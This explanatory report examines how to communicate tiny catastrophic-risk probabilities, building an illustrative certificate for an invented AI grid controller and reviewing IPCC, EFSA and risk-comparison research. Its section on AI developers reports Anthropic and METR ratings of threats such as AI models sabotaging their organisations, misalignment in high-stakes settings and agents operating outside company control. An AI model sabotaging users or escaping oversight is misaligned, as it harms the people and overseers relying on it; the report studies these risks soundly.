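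IPCC authors don't always follow it. One IPCC sentence calls it "very unlikely" that the average temperature for 2016–2035 will be more than 1.5 °C above the 1850–1900 average, but with only "medium confidence". Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, describe earlier interviews in which some authors treated the two scales as interchangeable, while others regarded confidence as a separate judgement about the quality of a likelihood estimate. If grid engineers disagreed like this, one might raise the bound to allow for doubt about the model, while another left it at 3 in a million and printed "medium confidence". A reader who saw a raised bound with "medium confidence" beside it could count the same doubt twice.

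Kause and colleagues asked IPCC authors in 2018 what range of probabilities they associated with different pairs of phrases. The figures show how often these answers fell within the official range for the likelihood phrase.

| Phrase | With "high confidence" | With "medium confidence" |
|---|---|---|
| "Likely" | 50% | 18% |
| "Very unlikely" | 42% | 20% |

Authors gave wider ranges, closer to 50%, when the confidence level was lower. Kause and colleagues cite other research suggesting that a confidence level can also affect how likely readers think an event is.

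By the IPCC's definitions this is a mistake, because each phrase has the same range at every level of confidence. But the formula from Ord and colleagues partly supports the instinct behind it. If the argument for a low probability may be unsound, the overall probability should usually be higher. A rating such as "medium" does not tell readers how much higher, so they will adjust it by different amounts.

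Combining evidence and agreement into one confidence level also causes problems. About 14% of the authors who answered would not assign a confidence level when the evidence was robust but agreement was low. One commented that evidence and agreement should not be "squashed into a single confidence statement". *Uncertainty* adds that the IPCC's focus on findings that authors can rate leaves out other kinds of knowledge, such as small-scale field studies. A certification scheme could similarly overlook harms that nobody knows how to model.

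*Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* proposes basing confidence levels on systematic reviews of the published evidence, so that others can trace and repeat the judgement. It also suggests interim steps for topics without such reviews. The proposal covers policies whose effects researchers have already measured. A new AI controller has no comparable record, so its first confidence ratings would depend mostly on expert judgement.

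### Three ways to show model doubt

The grid certificate could include model doubt in the number, print a rating beside it or list the assumptions on which it depends.

| Method | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| One number | "About 13 in a million per system-year, including our estimate of the chance that our models are wrong" |
| Separate rating | "At most 3 in a million per system-year. Quality of evidence: low" |
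| List of assumptions | "At most 3 in a million per system-year, provided that neighbouring grids can send emergency power and operators respond within ten minutes" |

Researchers have not compared these formats for tiny risks, so their effects are partly extrapolation.

A single number is easiest to compare with a legal limit, and it can change the decision. A regulator who tolerates 10 in a million would approve the controller at 3 in a million and reject it at 13. Residents would probably notice little difference, because people respond similarly to 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000. The main drawback is that the number mixes a calculated bound with a guess more than three times as large. Companies and regulators would argue about the guess. A company that chose 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000 would cut its total from 13 to 4 in a million without making the controller any safer.

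A rating leaves the calculated bound unchanged but warns readers not to rely on it too heavily. The Covid-19 experiments suggest that a "low" rating would make people trust and use the certificate less. But officials can't tell from "low" whether to compare the limit with 3, 13 or 100 in a million, so one may reject the controller while another approves it and asks for more research. The rating would also have to be compulsory, because readers seem to take a missing rating as a good sign.

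A list of assumptions lets officials check whether neighbouring grids have spare power, make ten-minute responses a condition of approval and suspend the certificate if either assumption fails. The IPCC's guidance asks authors to rate their confidence in specific assumptions when an estimate depends heavily on them. Residents would probably gain less from the list, since giving reasons made no detectable difference in the Covid-19 experiments and a long list is easy to skip.

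Lists and ratings are also easy to lose when somebody shortens the text. Van der Bles and colleagues recall the British government's 2002 dossier on Iraq's weapons. An official review later found that the public version left out or did not make clear the original assessments' warnings about the limits of the intelligence. Such editing would not remove model doubt that is included in the number itself.

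Engineers can list only the assumptions they know they are making. The designers of Castle Bravo would not have listed their assumption about lithium-7, because they had overlooked its effect. A regulator who checks every item on the controller's list may still underestimate the risk. The regulator would also need a rating or a numerical allowance for whatever the list leaves out.

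## How do AI developers and regulators state catastrophic risk now?

AI developers mostly describe catastrophic risk in words and rarely attach probabilities to them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes Risk Reports of more than 100 pages that sum up each danger with a rating such as "very low". These ratings rest on expert judgement rather than a calculated bound, so they already include uncertainty about the risk model.

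### Four ratings without numbers

In the February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company rated four threats.

| Threat | Rating |
|---|---|
| An AI model sabotages the organisation that uses it and so makes a later catastrophe more likely | Very low but not negligible |
| AI automates research so fast that it upsets the balance of power or causes catastrophic harm itself | Very low |
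| Individuals or small groups use AI to obtain known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
| Better-resourced groups use AI to create new kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty |

The summary table gives no probability, period or unit of exposure for any of its ratings. "Very low" could mean 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, and it could refer to a year or to the three to six months before the next report. Anthropic also describes the report as an assessment of its activities as a whole, so the ratings, unlike the grid controller's bound, do not apply to a single AI system.

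For each threat, Anthropic assesses both the risk that its models add to the risk from other developers and the total risk if every developer had similar models and practices. These two risks could differ greatly, but the table has only one rating per threat. The table also treats "low" and "very low" as separate ratings, while the summary just below it describes all four risks as "low", including those rated "very low".

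The description of sabotage includes one number. Anthropic is concerned with sabotage that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by, for example, 50% or more. This is the size of the effect, not the chance of it, and the description doesn't give the likelihood without sabotage. A 50% increase would raise a 1% chance of catastrophe to 1.5%, and a 10% chance to 15%. If "very low" means a 1 in 1,000 chance that sabotage has this effect, sabotage adds 5 in a million to the chance of a catastrophe in the first case and 50 in a million in the second.

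### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has rated the risk of sabotage or similar misaligned behaviour several times. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) used almost the same phrase as the company used in February. The wording changed in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and again in the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026).

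| Date | Rating |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Low |

With the third rating, Anthropic told readers that the risk had risen but not by how much. The risk could have risen by a tenth or tenfold and still been "very low".

In August, Anthropic made headlines by dropping the word "very" from its description of the risk. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* led with the change, as did most of the coverage, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Six months earlier, Anthropic had rated the sabotage risk from its Claude Opus 4.6 model "very low but not negligible". Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns*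 (2026) reported this as "low, but not negligible", and the missing word did not make news. Someone who read only the two Axios articles would have learned in August that the risk had risen to "low", the level the earlier article had already reported.

Readers who see only one label may hardly distinguish "very low" from "low", just as people who see one tiny probability hardly distinguish it from another. The August coverage gave readers both labels and a direction of change, which is easier to understand and probably more alarming. This is an extrapolation from experiments on other risks. Researchers could test it by showing one group "very low", another "low" and a third the change from one to the other, then asking each group for a probability.

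The Next Web reports that Anthropic raised the rating because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, although the company thought its arguments "likely still support" the old one. Senior staff disagreed about the change. Anthropic settled on "low" because it had become less certain, so the new word combines an estimate of the risk with doubt about that estimate, and readers can't tell which changed. In February, the company had stated the two separately for new kinds of weapon, as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". That wording is vague about both, but it shows readers that the risk and the uncertainty are separate.

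The definition of the threat being rated had also changed. In February, the sabotage threat included "more innocent mistakes" by AI models in high-stakes situations. By August, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the category had been renamed "misalignment in high-stakes settings" and no longer included honest mistakes. The higher rating therefore covers a narrower set of events in this respect, which a headline comparing only the two ratings would not show.

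Anthropic also retrospectively raised its February rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapon from "very low but not negligible" to "low", because the original assessment had left out part of the company's operations. The risk itself had not changed. Readers could not tell from the original rating how likely such an omission was. A bound of 3 in a million has the same problem when it covers only the models the engineers thought of.

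### Low probability or low expected harm?

For the August rating, Anthropic defined risk as the expected catastrophic harm that remains after its countermeasures. Mowshowitz describes how the company breaks this down. For each kind of misalignment, the risk is a product:

risk = P(misalignment occurs) × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that countermeasures fail to prevent

A "low" rating is therefore not the same as a low probability. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths and a 1 in 10 million chance of a billion deaths both give 100 expected deaths, so they would get the same rating.

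Anthropic also states the inputs to the product in words. It calls it "very unlikely" that its models have severe misalignment that shows up across many situations and that the company doesn't know about. If they do, it is "somewhat likely" that countermeasures would prevent the catastrophic harm. One reader might take these phrases to mean 5% and 60%, and another 1 in 10,000 and 80%. The first would multiply 0.05 by 0.4, the chance that countermeasures fail, and get 2%. The second would multiply 0.0001 by 0.2 and get 0.002%. Both have followed the argument correctly, but their probabilities differ by a factor of 1,000, and that excludes any disagreement about how large the harm would be.

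Mowshowitz found no strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium" in the 186-page report. He thought the risk was at least "low" and was inclined to call it "medium". Without numbers, readers can't tell whether he thinks a catastrophe is more likely than Anthropic does or uses the words differently.

### What METR could check

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and their risks, has reviewed several of Anthropic's ratings. For the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received an unredacted version and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic then revised the report, and METR (2026) reviewed the new version too.

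METR (2026) was more critical of February's "very low" rating for automated research. It judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported the rating and found significant problems with the rigour of the argument. METR would probably have disagreed with the rating on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it after seeing later evidence. A rating can thus be reasonable even when the published argument for it is inadequate. A reviewer with more evidence can notice this, but it is not apparent from the wording of the rating.

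In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. They disagreed about whether Anthropic's models had reached the company's early warning threshold, the point at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress compared with the time before AI sped it up. Anthropic thought they had not, while METR found it plausible that they had. Because the threshold includes a number, the two organisations could find out exactly where they disagreed.

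Agreement on a word is harder to interpret. If Anthropic's staff meant a probability of 1 in 10,000 and METR's meant 1 in 100, both could still accept "low". An outside review would then seem to confirm an estimate that the reviewers thought was 100 times too small. Nothing suggests that this happened, but readers couldn't tell from either organisation's wording if it had.

The public also sees less evidence than the reviewers do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative because it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

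The reviewers of the August misalignment section had narrower access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. "METR reviewed the rating" can therefore describe anything from reading one document to a long study of confidential data. If a summary doesn't describe the reviewers' access, readers have little idea how much weight to give the review.

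For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the nonprofit METR ran a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk that AI agents inside a company might start operating outside its control. If one team rates all four companies, "low" is more likely to mean the same thing for each, but regulators would still need a probability to compare that rating with a legal limit.

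### Capability levels instead of probabilities

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have based their safety policies on what a model can do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework used two capability levels. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one with "Critical" capability could open unprecedented routes. OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set out critical capability levels at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company took further precautions.

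Capabilities are easier to measure than the probability of a catastrophe. Anthropic, for example, tested whether its unreleased Model 2 could find the causes of research problems that its staff had already solved. According to Mowshowitz, the model succeeded on 62.8% of them, and the company thinks a model able to replace its research staff would reach about 85%. Such scores are precise, but they are not probabilities of harm, which also depend on how many people can misuse a model. A less capable model that millions can misuse may be more dangerous than a highly capable one that few can.

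When test results are unclear, companies say that they cannot rule out a dangerous capability. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. The phrase describes the state of the evidence, and OpenAI could have used it whether it thought the chance that Astra had reached the critical level was 1% or 60%. It is useful as a rule for action because it puts the burden of proof on the developer, but it gives the public almost no information about the size of the risk.

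Anthropic uses another wording for investors. According to Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026), it told them it was possible that its models would develop too fast for the company to put adequate safety measures in place. "Possible" draws attention to the chance that this will happen, while the Risk Report's "low" draws attention to the chance that it won't. The wording differs partly because the documents have different purposes. Companies that sell shares list what could go wrong so that investors can't later complain that they weren't warned, whereas in a Risk Report the company also has to justify continuing to develop the models.

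The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards. Its entry *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), whose text is AI-generated, includes Anthropic's August report because the models could plausibly lead to harm. Anthropic's description of the risk as "low" is compatible with the monitor's description of it as "credible", but people who read only one of them would probably form very different views of the danger.

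### What Europe and California require

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. Signatories have to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, such as large-scale harm from a cyberattack or from losing control of an AI system. They may use numbers or words. The code's examples include a score such as "moderate", "unlikely" paired with "high" impact, and a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros.

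Signatories must also decide in advance which risks they will accept. They define measurable tiers of risk in terms of a model's capabilities, may add estimates of the risk itself, and must leave a safety margin. The code doesn't set a maximum probability, so one company could reject a risk that another accepts. It also seems to allow companies to give the estimate as a verbal rating, as Anthropic does.

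California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an AI model will contribute to a single incident of certain kinds that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish how they assess such risks and must send summaries of their assessments of risks from using their models internally to the state. Like the European code, the law sets no maximum probability, and it describes likelihood only as "foreseeable and material", although it gives numbers for the size of the harm.

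Anthropic's ratings are easy to misread because California defines catastrophic risk differently. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and it addresses California's definition in separate documents. A Californian official who reads that catastrophic risk is "very low" might assume that this covers an incident with 60 deaths, but Anthropic was rating larger disasters, which are usually less likely.

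SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This may give companies a reason to prefer words to numbers. A prosecutor would find it hard to show that "very low" was false, because nobody has defined it. "At most 3 in a million per year" is easier to challenge, because experts can check the calculation and assumptions. The exception should protect a developer who calculated the bound carefully and turned out to be wrong, but a cautious lawyer might still advise against publishing the number.

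### Should regulators set a numerical limit?

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, a 2024 paper by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, compares two kinds of limit. A capability threshold describes what an AI system must not be able to do without stronger protections. A risk threshold describes how much risk is too much. For example, it might require that an AI system raise the probability of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by no more than a given number of percentage points. The paper describes risk thresholds as more principled but harder to apply reliably, so it recommends that companies use them to help set capability thresholds and then base most decisions on capabilities. It argues that regulators should ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable.

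Numbers also make it harder to change a limit unnoticed. The Next Web reports that in 2026 Anthropic reworded its threshold for new kinds of weapon. The old version applied to AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, and the new one applies to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The new version may well describe the danger better, but readers have to think hard about whether it is stricter or looser. If a regulator raised a limit from 3 to 10 in a million, everybody would see that the rule had become looser.

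The best argument against giving numbers is that nobody knows them well enough. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic wrote of automated research that the probabilities were difficult to assess and that the company had no "consensus on a specific likelihood". A figure such as 1 in 10,000 would hide that disagreement. The 1975 reactor study shows the risk of publishing tiny probabilities with too narrow a margin of error, and AI developers have much less accident data than the reactor engineers had.

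Lack of consensus is a reason not to publish a single figure, but Anthropic could still publish the lowest and highest probabilities that its staff are prepared to defend, with the reasons for the difference. Readers would then know whether the dispute over "very low" and "low" was between 1 in a million and 2 in a million or between 1 in a million and 1 in 100. However, the range would consist of opinions, so it would carry less weight than a credal set built from models that fit the evidence. Staff might also hesitate to give the highest figure if they knew it would make headlines.

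Whether developers should state a probability depends on how well people understand the way the harm would happen. Engineers can count failures of a power grid's components and calculate how they combine. Anthropic calls the threat of new kinds of weapon "inherently uncertain", and a probability for it would be mostly a guess about what a few unknown people will attempt. Regulators could reasonably demand a calculated bound for grid failures and accept a rough range, or a capability threshold, for new weapons. But they should not assume a risk is low because it has no number.

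### "10%" and "20%" reach the public

Numerical estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe became widely known in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, accused leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, supported Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%.

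Other well-known estimates were similar, and most had been public for some time. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, had put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%. Elon Musk had put the risk as high as 20%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". The figures are hard to compare because Hubinger's estimate covers ten years, while the others, as Axios quotes them, specify no period. Going "really, really badly" may also include outcomes in which people survive.

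Axios describes an online panic and growing concern in Washington, where Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence. According to the article, people in AI laboratories can use a 10% estimate as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside the laboratories compared it with the risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor, for which hardly anyone would accept such odds. A chance of 1 in 10 is also much easier to evaluate than 3 in a million.

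The episode is weak evidence about the effect of numbers. Views of a post measure attention rather than belief, and the figures appeared alongside a resignation and an accusation that a senior employee supported. Hubinger also wrote that AI could kill all humans, which might have caused nearly as much alarm without a percentage. The episode still shows that a figure specialists had discussed for years can shock people who see it for the first time.

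These estimates answer a different question from a harm certificate or a Risk Report.

| Statement | Event | Scope | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's "over 10%" | Human extinction | AI worldwide over the next decade, including systems that nobody has built yet | Personal forecast |
| Anthropic's "low" in August | Catastrophic harm from misalignment | Anthropic's models up to 15 July 2026 | Verbal rating |
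| The grid certificate's "at most 3 in a million" | Deadly blackout | One controller for one year | Upper bound that depends on three world models |

The first two can both be right. Hubinger himself co-wrote the internal review that Anthropic published with its pilot report in 2025, in which Bowman and colleagues called the risk from the company's models at the time very low. Suppose five developers each assess their models twice a year for ten years, making 100 assessments. If the period covered by each assessment carries an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction, the chance over the decade is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%, even though each developer could call its own risk "very low" every time. The real risk is unlikely to stay constant, and a forecaster who expects future systems to be far more dangerous could put today's risk well below 1 in 1,000 per assessment and still arrive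 at 10% overall.

The plane comparison mixes up these scopes too. Axios imagines Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a 1 in 10 chance of ending in catastrophe. That would be alarming, and a reason to ask what Boeing planned to build next, but it would not be the risk of the flight they were about to take. Similarly, a forecast of 10% for AI as a whole is no evidence that the grid controller's bound of 3 in a million is wrong, and a company does not address the forecast by citing that bound.

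## What should an AI harm certificate say?

A harm certificate has to serve analysts who can check the calculation, an official who has to decide, and residents who may read only a few sentences. EFSA, the European Union's food safety authority, has the same problem with its scientific opinions. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019) gives EFSA's rules for three levels of reader. "Entry" readers may see only a headline and the first paragraphs, "informed" readers want the main reasons, and "technical" readers want the full assessment. No version may sound more or less certain than the assessment.

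These rules are a reasonable starting point, but they have been only partly tested. Hart and colleagues drew on 57 papers and two studies of EFSA's audiences, and used their judgement where evidence was lacking. Most of the research measured how people felt about a risk after reading a message, not whether they understood the message.

### Nine fields

The table lists what the grid controller's certificate should contain. "Tested" means experiments on other risks have shown either the misreading or a benefit from the information. "Extrapolated" means the experiments used a different kind of number or message. "Untested" means the case for the field rests on reasoning or past events. Nobody appears to have tested any of these fields on an AI certificate.

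| Field | Misreading it prevents | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The figure covers every kind of harm | Untested |
| Unit and period | The figure covers all controllers, or a controller's whole service life | Tested |
| Lowest and highest probability | The bound is the engineers' best estimate | Extrapolated |
| Total for the planned deployment | A tiny risk for one grid is a tiny risk for the country | Tested for longer periods, extrapolated to many systems |
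| Models admitted | Values in the middle of the range are the most likely | Extrapolated |
| Assumptions that void the bound | The bound holds whatever happens | Untested |
| Rating of the evidence | The evidence must be good, because nobody says otherwise | Tested |
| Limit | Any number this small means "safe" | Extrapolated |
| Who computed and checked it | A goal is a calculation, or a quick review was a thorough one | Untested |

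The harm field must state whether a blackout counts when nothing in the controller failed. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, point out that accidents in complex systems often come from unexpected interactions between components that each work correctly. A controller could disconnect a district exactly as its designers intended and still cause a death, and a certificate that counted only malfunctions would omit that death.

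Bloomfield and Rushby consider guaranteed-safe AI speculative, but what they call assurance is much like a harm certificate, a justified claim that failures stay below a bound. Their example is one failure in a million demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the system has to act. A controller that sends an instruction every four seconds faces about 7.9 million demands a year, so that bound would allow about eight failures a year. "One in a million" could therefore describe a very safe controller or a terrible one, depending on the unit.

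Hart and colleagues tell assessors to give both ends of a range for the probability, and warn that people tend to anchor on a bound if they see no other value. In one of their examples, a panel is 90% certain that a virus will affect at most 3 in 10,000 sheep. The grid engineers can give such a bound but can't say how certain they are of it, because they don't know how likely it is that one of their models is adequate.

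One EFSA rule does not suit tiny risks. For entry-level readers, Hart and colleagues recommend describing the more likely outcome as a percentage of certainty. The controller's certificate would then state at least 99.9997% certainty that a year will pass without a deadly blackout. Model A alone would give 99.999998%, and few readers would notice that the two risks differ by a factor of 150. The wording also draws attention away from the harm.

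The certificate should specify who checks each assumption and how often, because assumptions can stop being true. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them, so that earlier safety tests no longer apply. Grid operators could likewise become less alert after five quiet years and take longer than ten minutes to respond.

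### A table for the analysts

The analysts' version contains everything. Details that the running example has not yet supplied, such as the inspection dates, are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm | A deadly blackout: a power cut that the controller causes and in which at least one person dies, even if the controller works as designed. Excludes injuries and blackouts with other causes |
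| Unit and period | One controller on one regional grid for one year (one system-year) |
| Lowest and highest probability | 0.02 and 3 in a million per system-year. No best estimate |
| Total for the planned deployment | 1,000 grids for ten years: at most a 3% chance of at least one deadly blackout. A shared flaw could cause many in the same year |
| Models admitted | A: 0.02 in a million. B: 0.4 in a million. C: 3 in a million. They differ on how often faults coincide with storms and how quickly operators step in. An annex lists the models that the engineers rejected, with reasons |
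| Assumptions that void the bound | Neighbouring grids can send emergency power, even if they use the same controller (the grid company checks monthly). Operators respond within ten minutes (the regulator tests twice a year). The software does not change |
| Rating of the evidence | Low. Nobody has compared the models with a grid that runs the controller. The figures leave out the chance that all three models are wrong |
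| Limit | No admitted model may give more than 10 in a million per system-year. The controller meets this limit. The law sets no limit for the total |
| Who computed and checked it | The company's engineers computed the figures. An independent laboratory repeated the calculation and rated the evidence, but built no model of its own. Next review: in 12 months |

The annex lists rejected models because engineers can lower the bound by discarding a model. An analyst can then ask why model D, for example, was rejected. The gap between 3 and 10 in a million allows for doubt about the models.

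Medicine offers the best evidence that people can use such a table. Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin designed the drug facts box, a one-page table that gives a drug's benefits and harms in numbers. In a trial that Dartmouth Medicine describes, 72% of people who saw the boxes correctly identified how much a drug called Concor reduced the risk of a heart attack, compared with 9% of a control group. In the control group, 65% overestimated the benefit by a factor of ten or more. Woloshin says in WNYC's *How Well Does A Drug Work* that 68% of people who saw the boxes chose the better of two drugs, compared with about 30% of those who saw standard information such as an advertisement.

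The difference is large, but advertisements are a weak comparison, and a plain paragraph with the same numbers might have done nearly as well as the box. The wider evidence is also thin. *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension* reports that only two small trials of fact boxes were eligible for a guideline on health information. Both had favourable results, but the guideline made no clear recommendation. The trials also involved patients' choices about treatment, so they provide little evidence about a bound of 3 in a million.

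### A paragraph for the official

The official may have ten minutes and no background in probability. This version puts the decision first and explains each figure where it appears:

> The company asks to run its AI controller on 1,000 regional power grids for ten years. Its engineers have three models of how the controller could cause a deadly blackout, one in which at least one person dies. The models give chances of 0.02, 0.4 and 3 in a million per grid per year, and the engineers cannot tell from the evidence which is closest to the truth. The highest figure is below the legal limit of 10 in a million. Over the whole plan, it means at most a 3% chance of at least one deadly blackout, and a shared flaw could cause many at once. These figures hold only if neighbouring grids can send emergency power, operators respond within ten minutes and the software does not change. They also leave out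 the chance that all three models are wrong. An independent laboratory repeated the calculation but built no model of its own. It rates the evidence as weak because nobody has compared the models with a grid that runs the controller. A regulator who would refuse the plan if the highest figure were known to be exactly right would need more evidence before approving it.

The last sentence uses Kent's test from the collider dispute.

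The law limits only the risk per grid, but the paragraph gives the total because the official is approving the whole plan. An official who saw only "3 in a million, limit 10 in a million" could unknowingly approve a 3% chance of a deadly blackout.

### Four sentences for the public

Residents need to know what could happen, how likely it is on their own grid and how far to trust the figure:

> Engineers have three estimates of the chance that the AI controller on this power grid causes a fatal power cut, and the highest is 3 in a million per year. The real chance may be much lower, but the engineers cannot rule out the highest estimate, and all three could be wrong. If 1,000 grids use the controller for ten years, as planned, the chance of at least one fatal power cut is no more than 3% under the highest estimate. The legal limit for each grid is 10 in a million per year, and the regulator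 will review the figure every year.

The third sentence will alarm some people, and the company would probably like to remove it. But if it does, a campaign group can do the multiplication in a minute, and residents may then wonder why the company had not told them.

Research cited by Hart and colleagues gives some support for promising a review. People accepted uncertainty from the scientific process more readily than uncertainty from government inaction. Hart and colleagues infer that a message is less likely to cause alarm if it also describes what the authorities are doing about the uncertainty.

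The shorter versions drop or compress some fields, but they keep every field that changes what the number means.

| Field | The official's paragraph | The public's sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Must keep | Must keep |
| Unit and period | Must keep | Must keep |
| Lowest and highest probability | Must keep both | Must keep the highest, and may replace the lowest with "may be much lower" |
| Total for the planned deployment | Must keep | Must keep |
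| Models admitted | May drop how they differ and which models the engineers rejected | May drop everything except the number of estimates |
| Assumptions that void the bound | Must keep, but may drop the inspection schedule | May drop |
| Rating of the evidence | Must keep, with the reason | May replace with "all three could be wrong" |
| Limit | Must keep | Must keep |
| Who computed and checked it | Must keep what the reviewers did | May drop |

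The public version's most doubtful omission is the list of assumptions. Some residents would know better than the regulator whether operators really respond within ten minutes. A link to the longer versions would give them the list, but few readers are likely to click it.

### Should the certificate compare the risk with others?

People find a tiny probability hard to judge without something to compare it with, so a certificate needs at least one comparison. But a company usually chooses comparisons that make its risk look small. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American industry body, published a manual to help plant managers explain emissions to their neighbours. In that manual, *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons*, Covello, Slovic and Sandman (1988) ranked comparisons by how acceptable they expected the public to find them. The examples for the controller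 are new.

| Rank | Kinds of comparison | Example for the controller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same risk at another time, a legal standard, other estimates of the same risk | 3 in a million against a limit of 10 in a million |
| 2 | Acting or not acting, alternative solutions, the same risk elsewhere | The controller against the equipment it replaces |
| 3 | Average or peak risk, one source of a harm against all sources | The controller's share of all deadly blackouts |
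| 4 | Costs, benefits, other causes of the same harm | The risk against the saving on electricity bills |
| 5 | Unrelated risks | The controller against lightning or driving |

The manual's chapter *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons* explains the bottom rank with the example of a manager who tells a public meeting that the plant is less dangerous than the drive there. People in the audience chose to drive and have some control over that risk, but the plant's managers imposed the emissions on them. The comparison seems to imply that anyone who drives has lost the right to object. The manual advises managers to openly acknowledge their stake in the matter and not to ask for trust.

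The ranking was based on experience. Roth, Morgan and colleagues (1990) tested it in *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons* by asking four diverse groups to judge 14 of the manual's example statements about a plant that emits ethylene oxide, a gas that can cause cancer. The groups' judgements did not correlate with the ranking.

Critics suspected the scenario was too friendly, because people might resent risk comparisons only in a real conflict. Johnson (2003), in *Are Some Risk Comparisons More Effective Under Conflict*, repeated the study with over 200 New Jersey residents and added a scenario with an unfamiliar manager and a hostile town. The ranking failed in both scenarios. Over half of all ratings were positive, and people differed so much that no single ranking would have suited everyone.

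*Risk Comparisons, Conflict, and Risk Acceptability Claims* (Johnson, 2004) then tested the implication the manual had warned against. Some of the 303 participants read comparisons that ended with a claim that the factory's risks should be acceptable to them. The claim did not lower their ratings of the comparisons. But the comparisons also did not significantly lower people's estimates of the risk, so they may have been harmless partly because they had little effect.

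*What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons* (Slovic, Kraus and Covello, 1990), which shares two authors with the manual, replied to Roth's study with an experiment in which 117 people acted as jurors in a case about asbestos in a school. All of them read that three years at the school added 0.23 deaths per million students over a lifetime. Of those given only that number, 54% found the company that supplied the asbestos guilty of exposing people to unreasonable risk. A second group also saw a table in which smoking, diet drinks and peanut butter were more dangerous, and only 30% found the company guilty. A third group saw the table and an opposing expert's objection that children cannot choose their school's air and that accepting one risk does not make a smaller one acceptable, and 52% found the company guilty.

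The groups were small, so the size of the table's effect is uncertain. When the 30 people who had judged by the number alone then saw the table without the criticism, 21 lowered their rating of the risk, but only two changed their verdict from guilty to not guilty. Still, the experiment is a better reason than the ranking to leave unrelated risks out of a certificate. The public may not mind comparisons with such risks, but one critic can undo the comparisons' effect, and an approval hearing for an AI controller will have critics. The experiment also shows that a number given alone is not neutral, since more than half of the jurors convicted over a risk below one in a million.

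The certificate should therefore compare the highest estimate with the legal limit and the other two estimates. If the regulator knows how often the existing equipment causes deadly blackouts, the certificate should also include that figure. Suppose it is 20 in a million per system-year. An official who rejected the controller because 3 in a million seemed too high would be keeping equipment with nearly seven times the risk.

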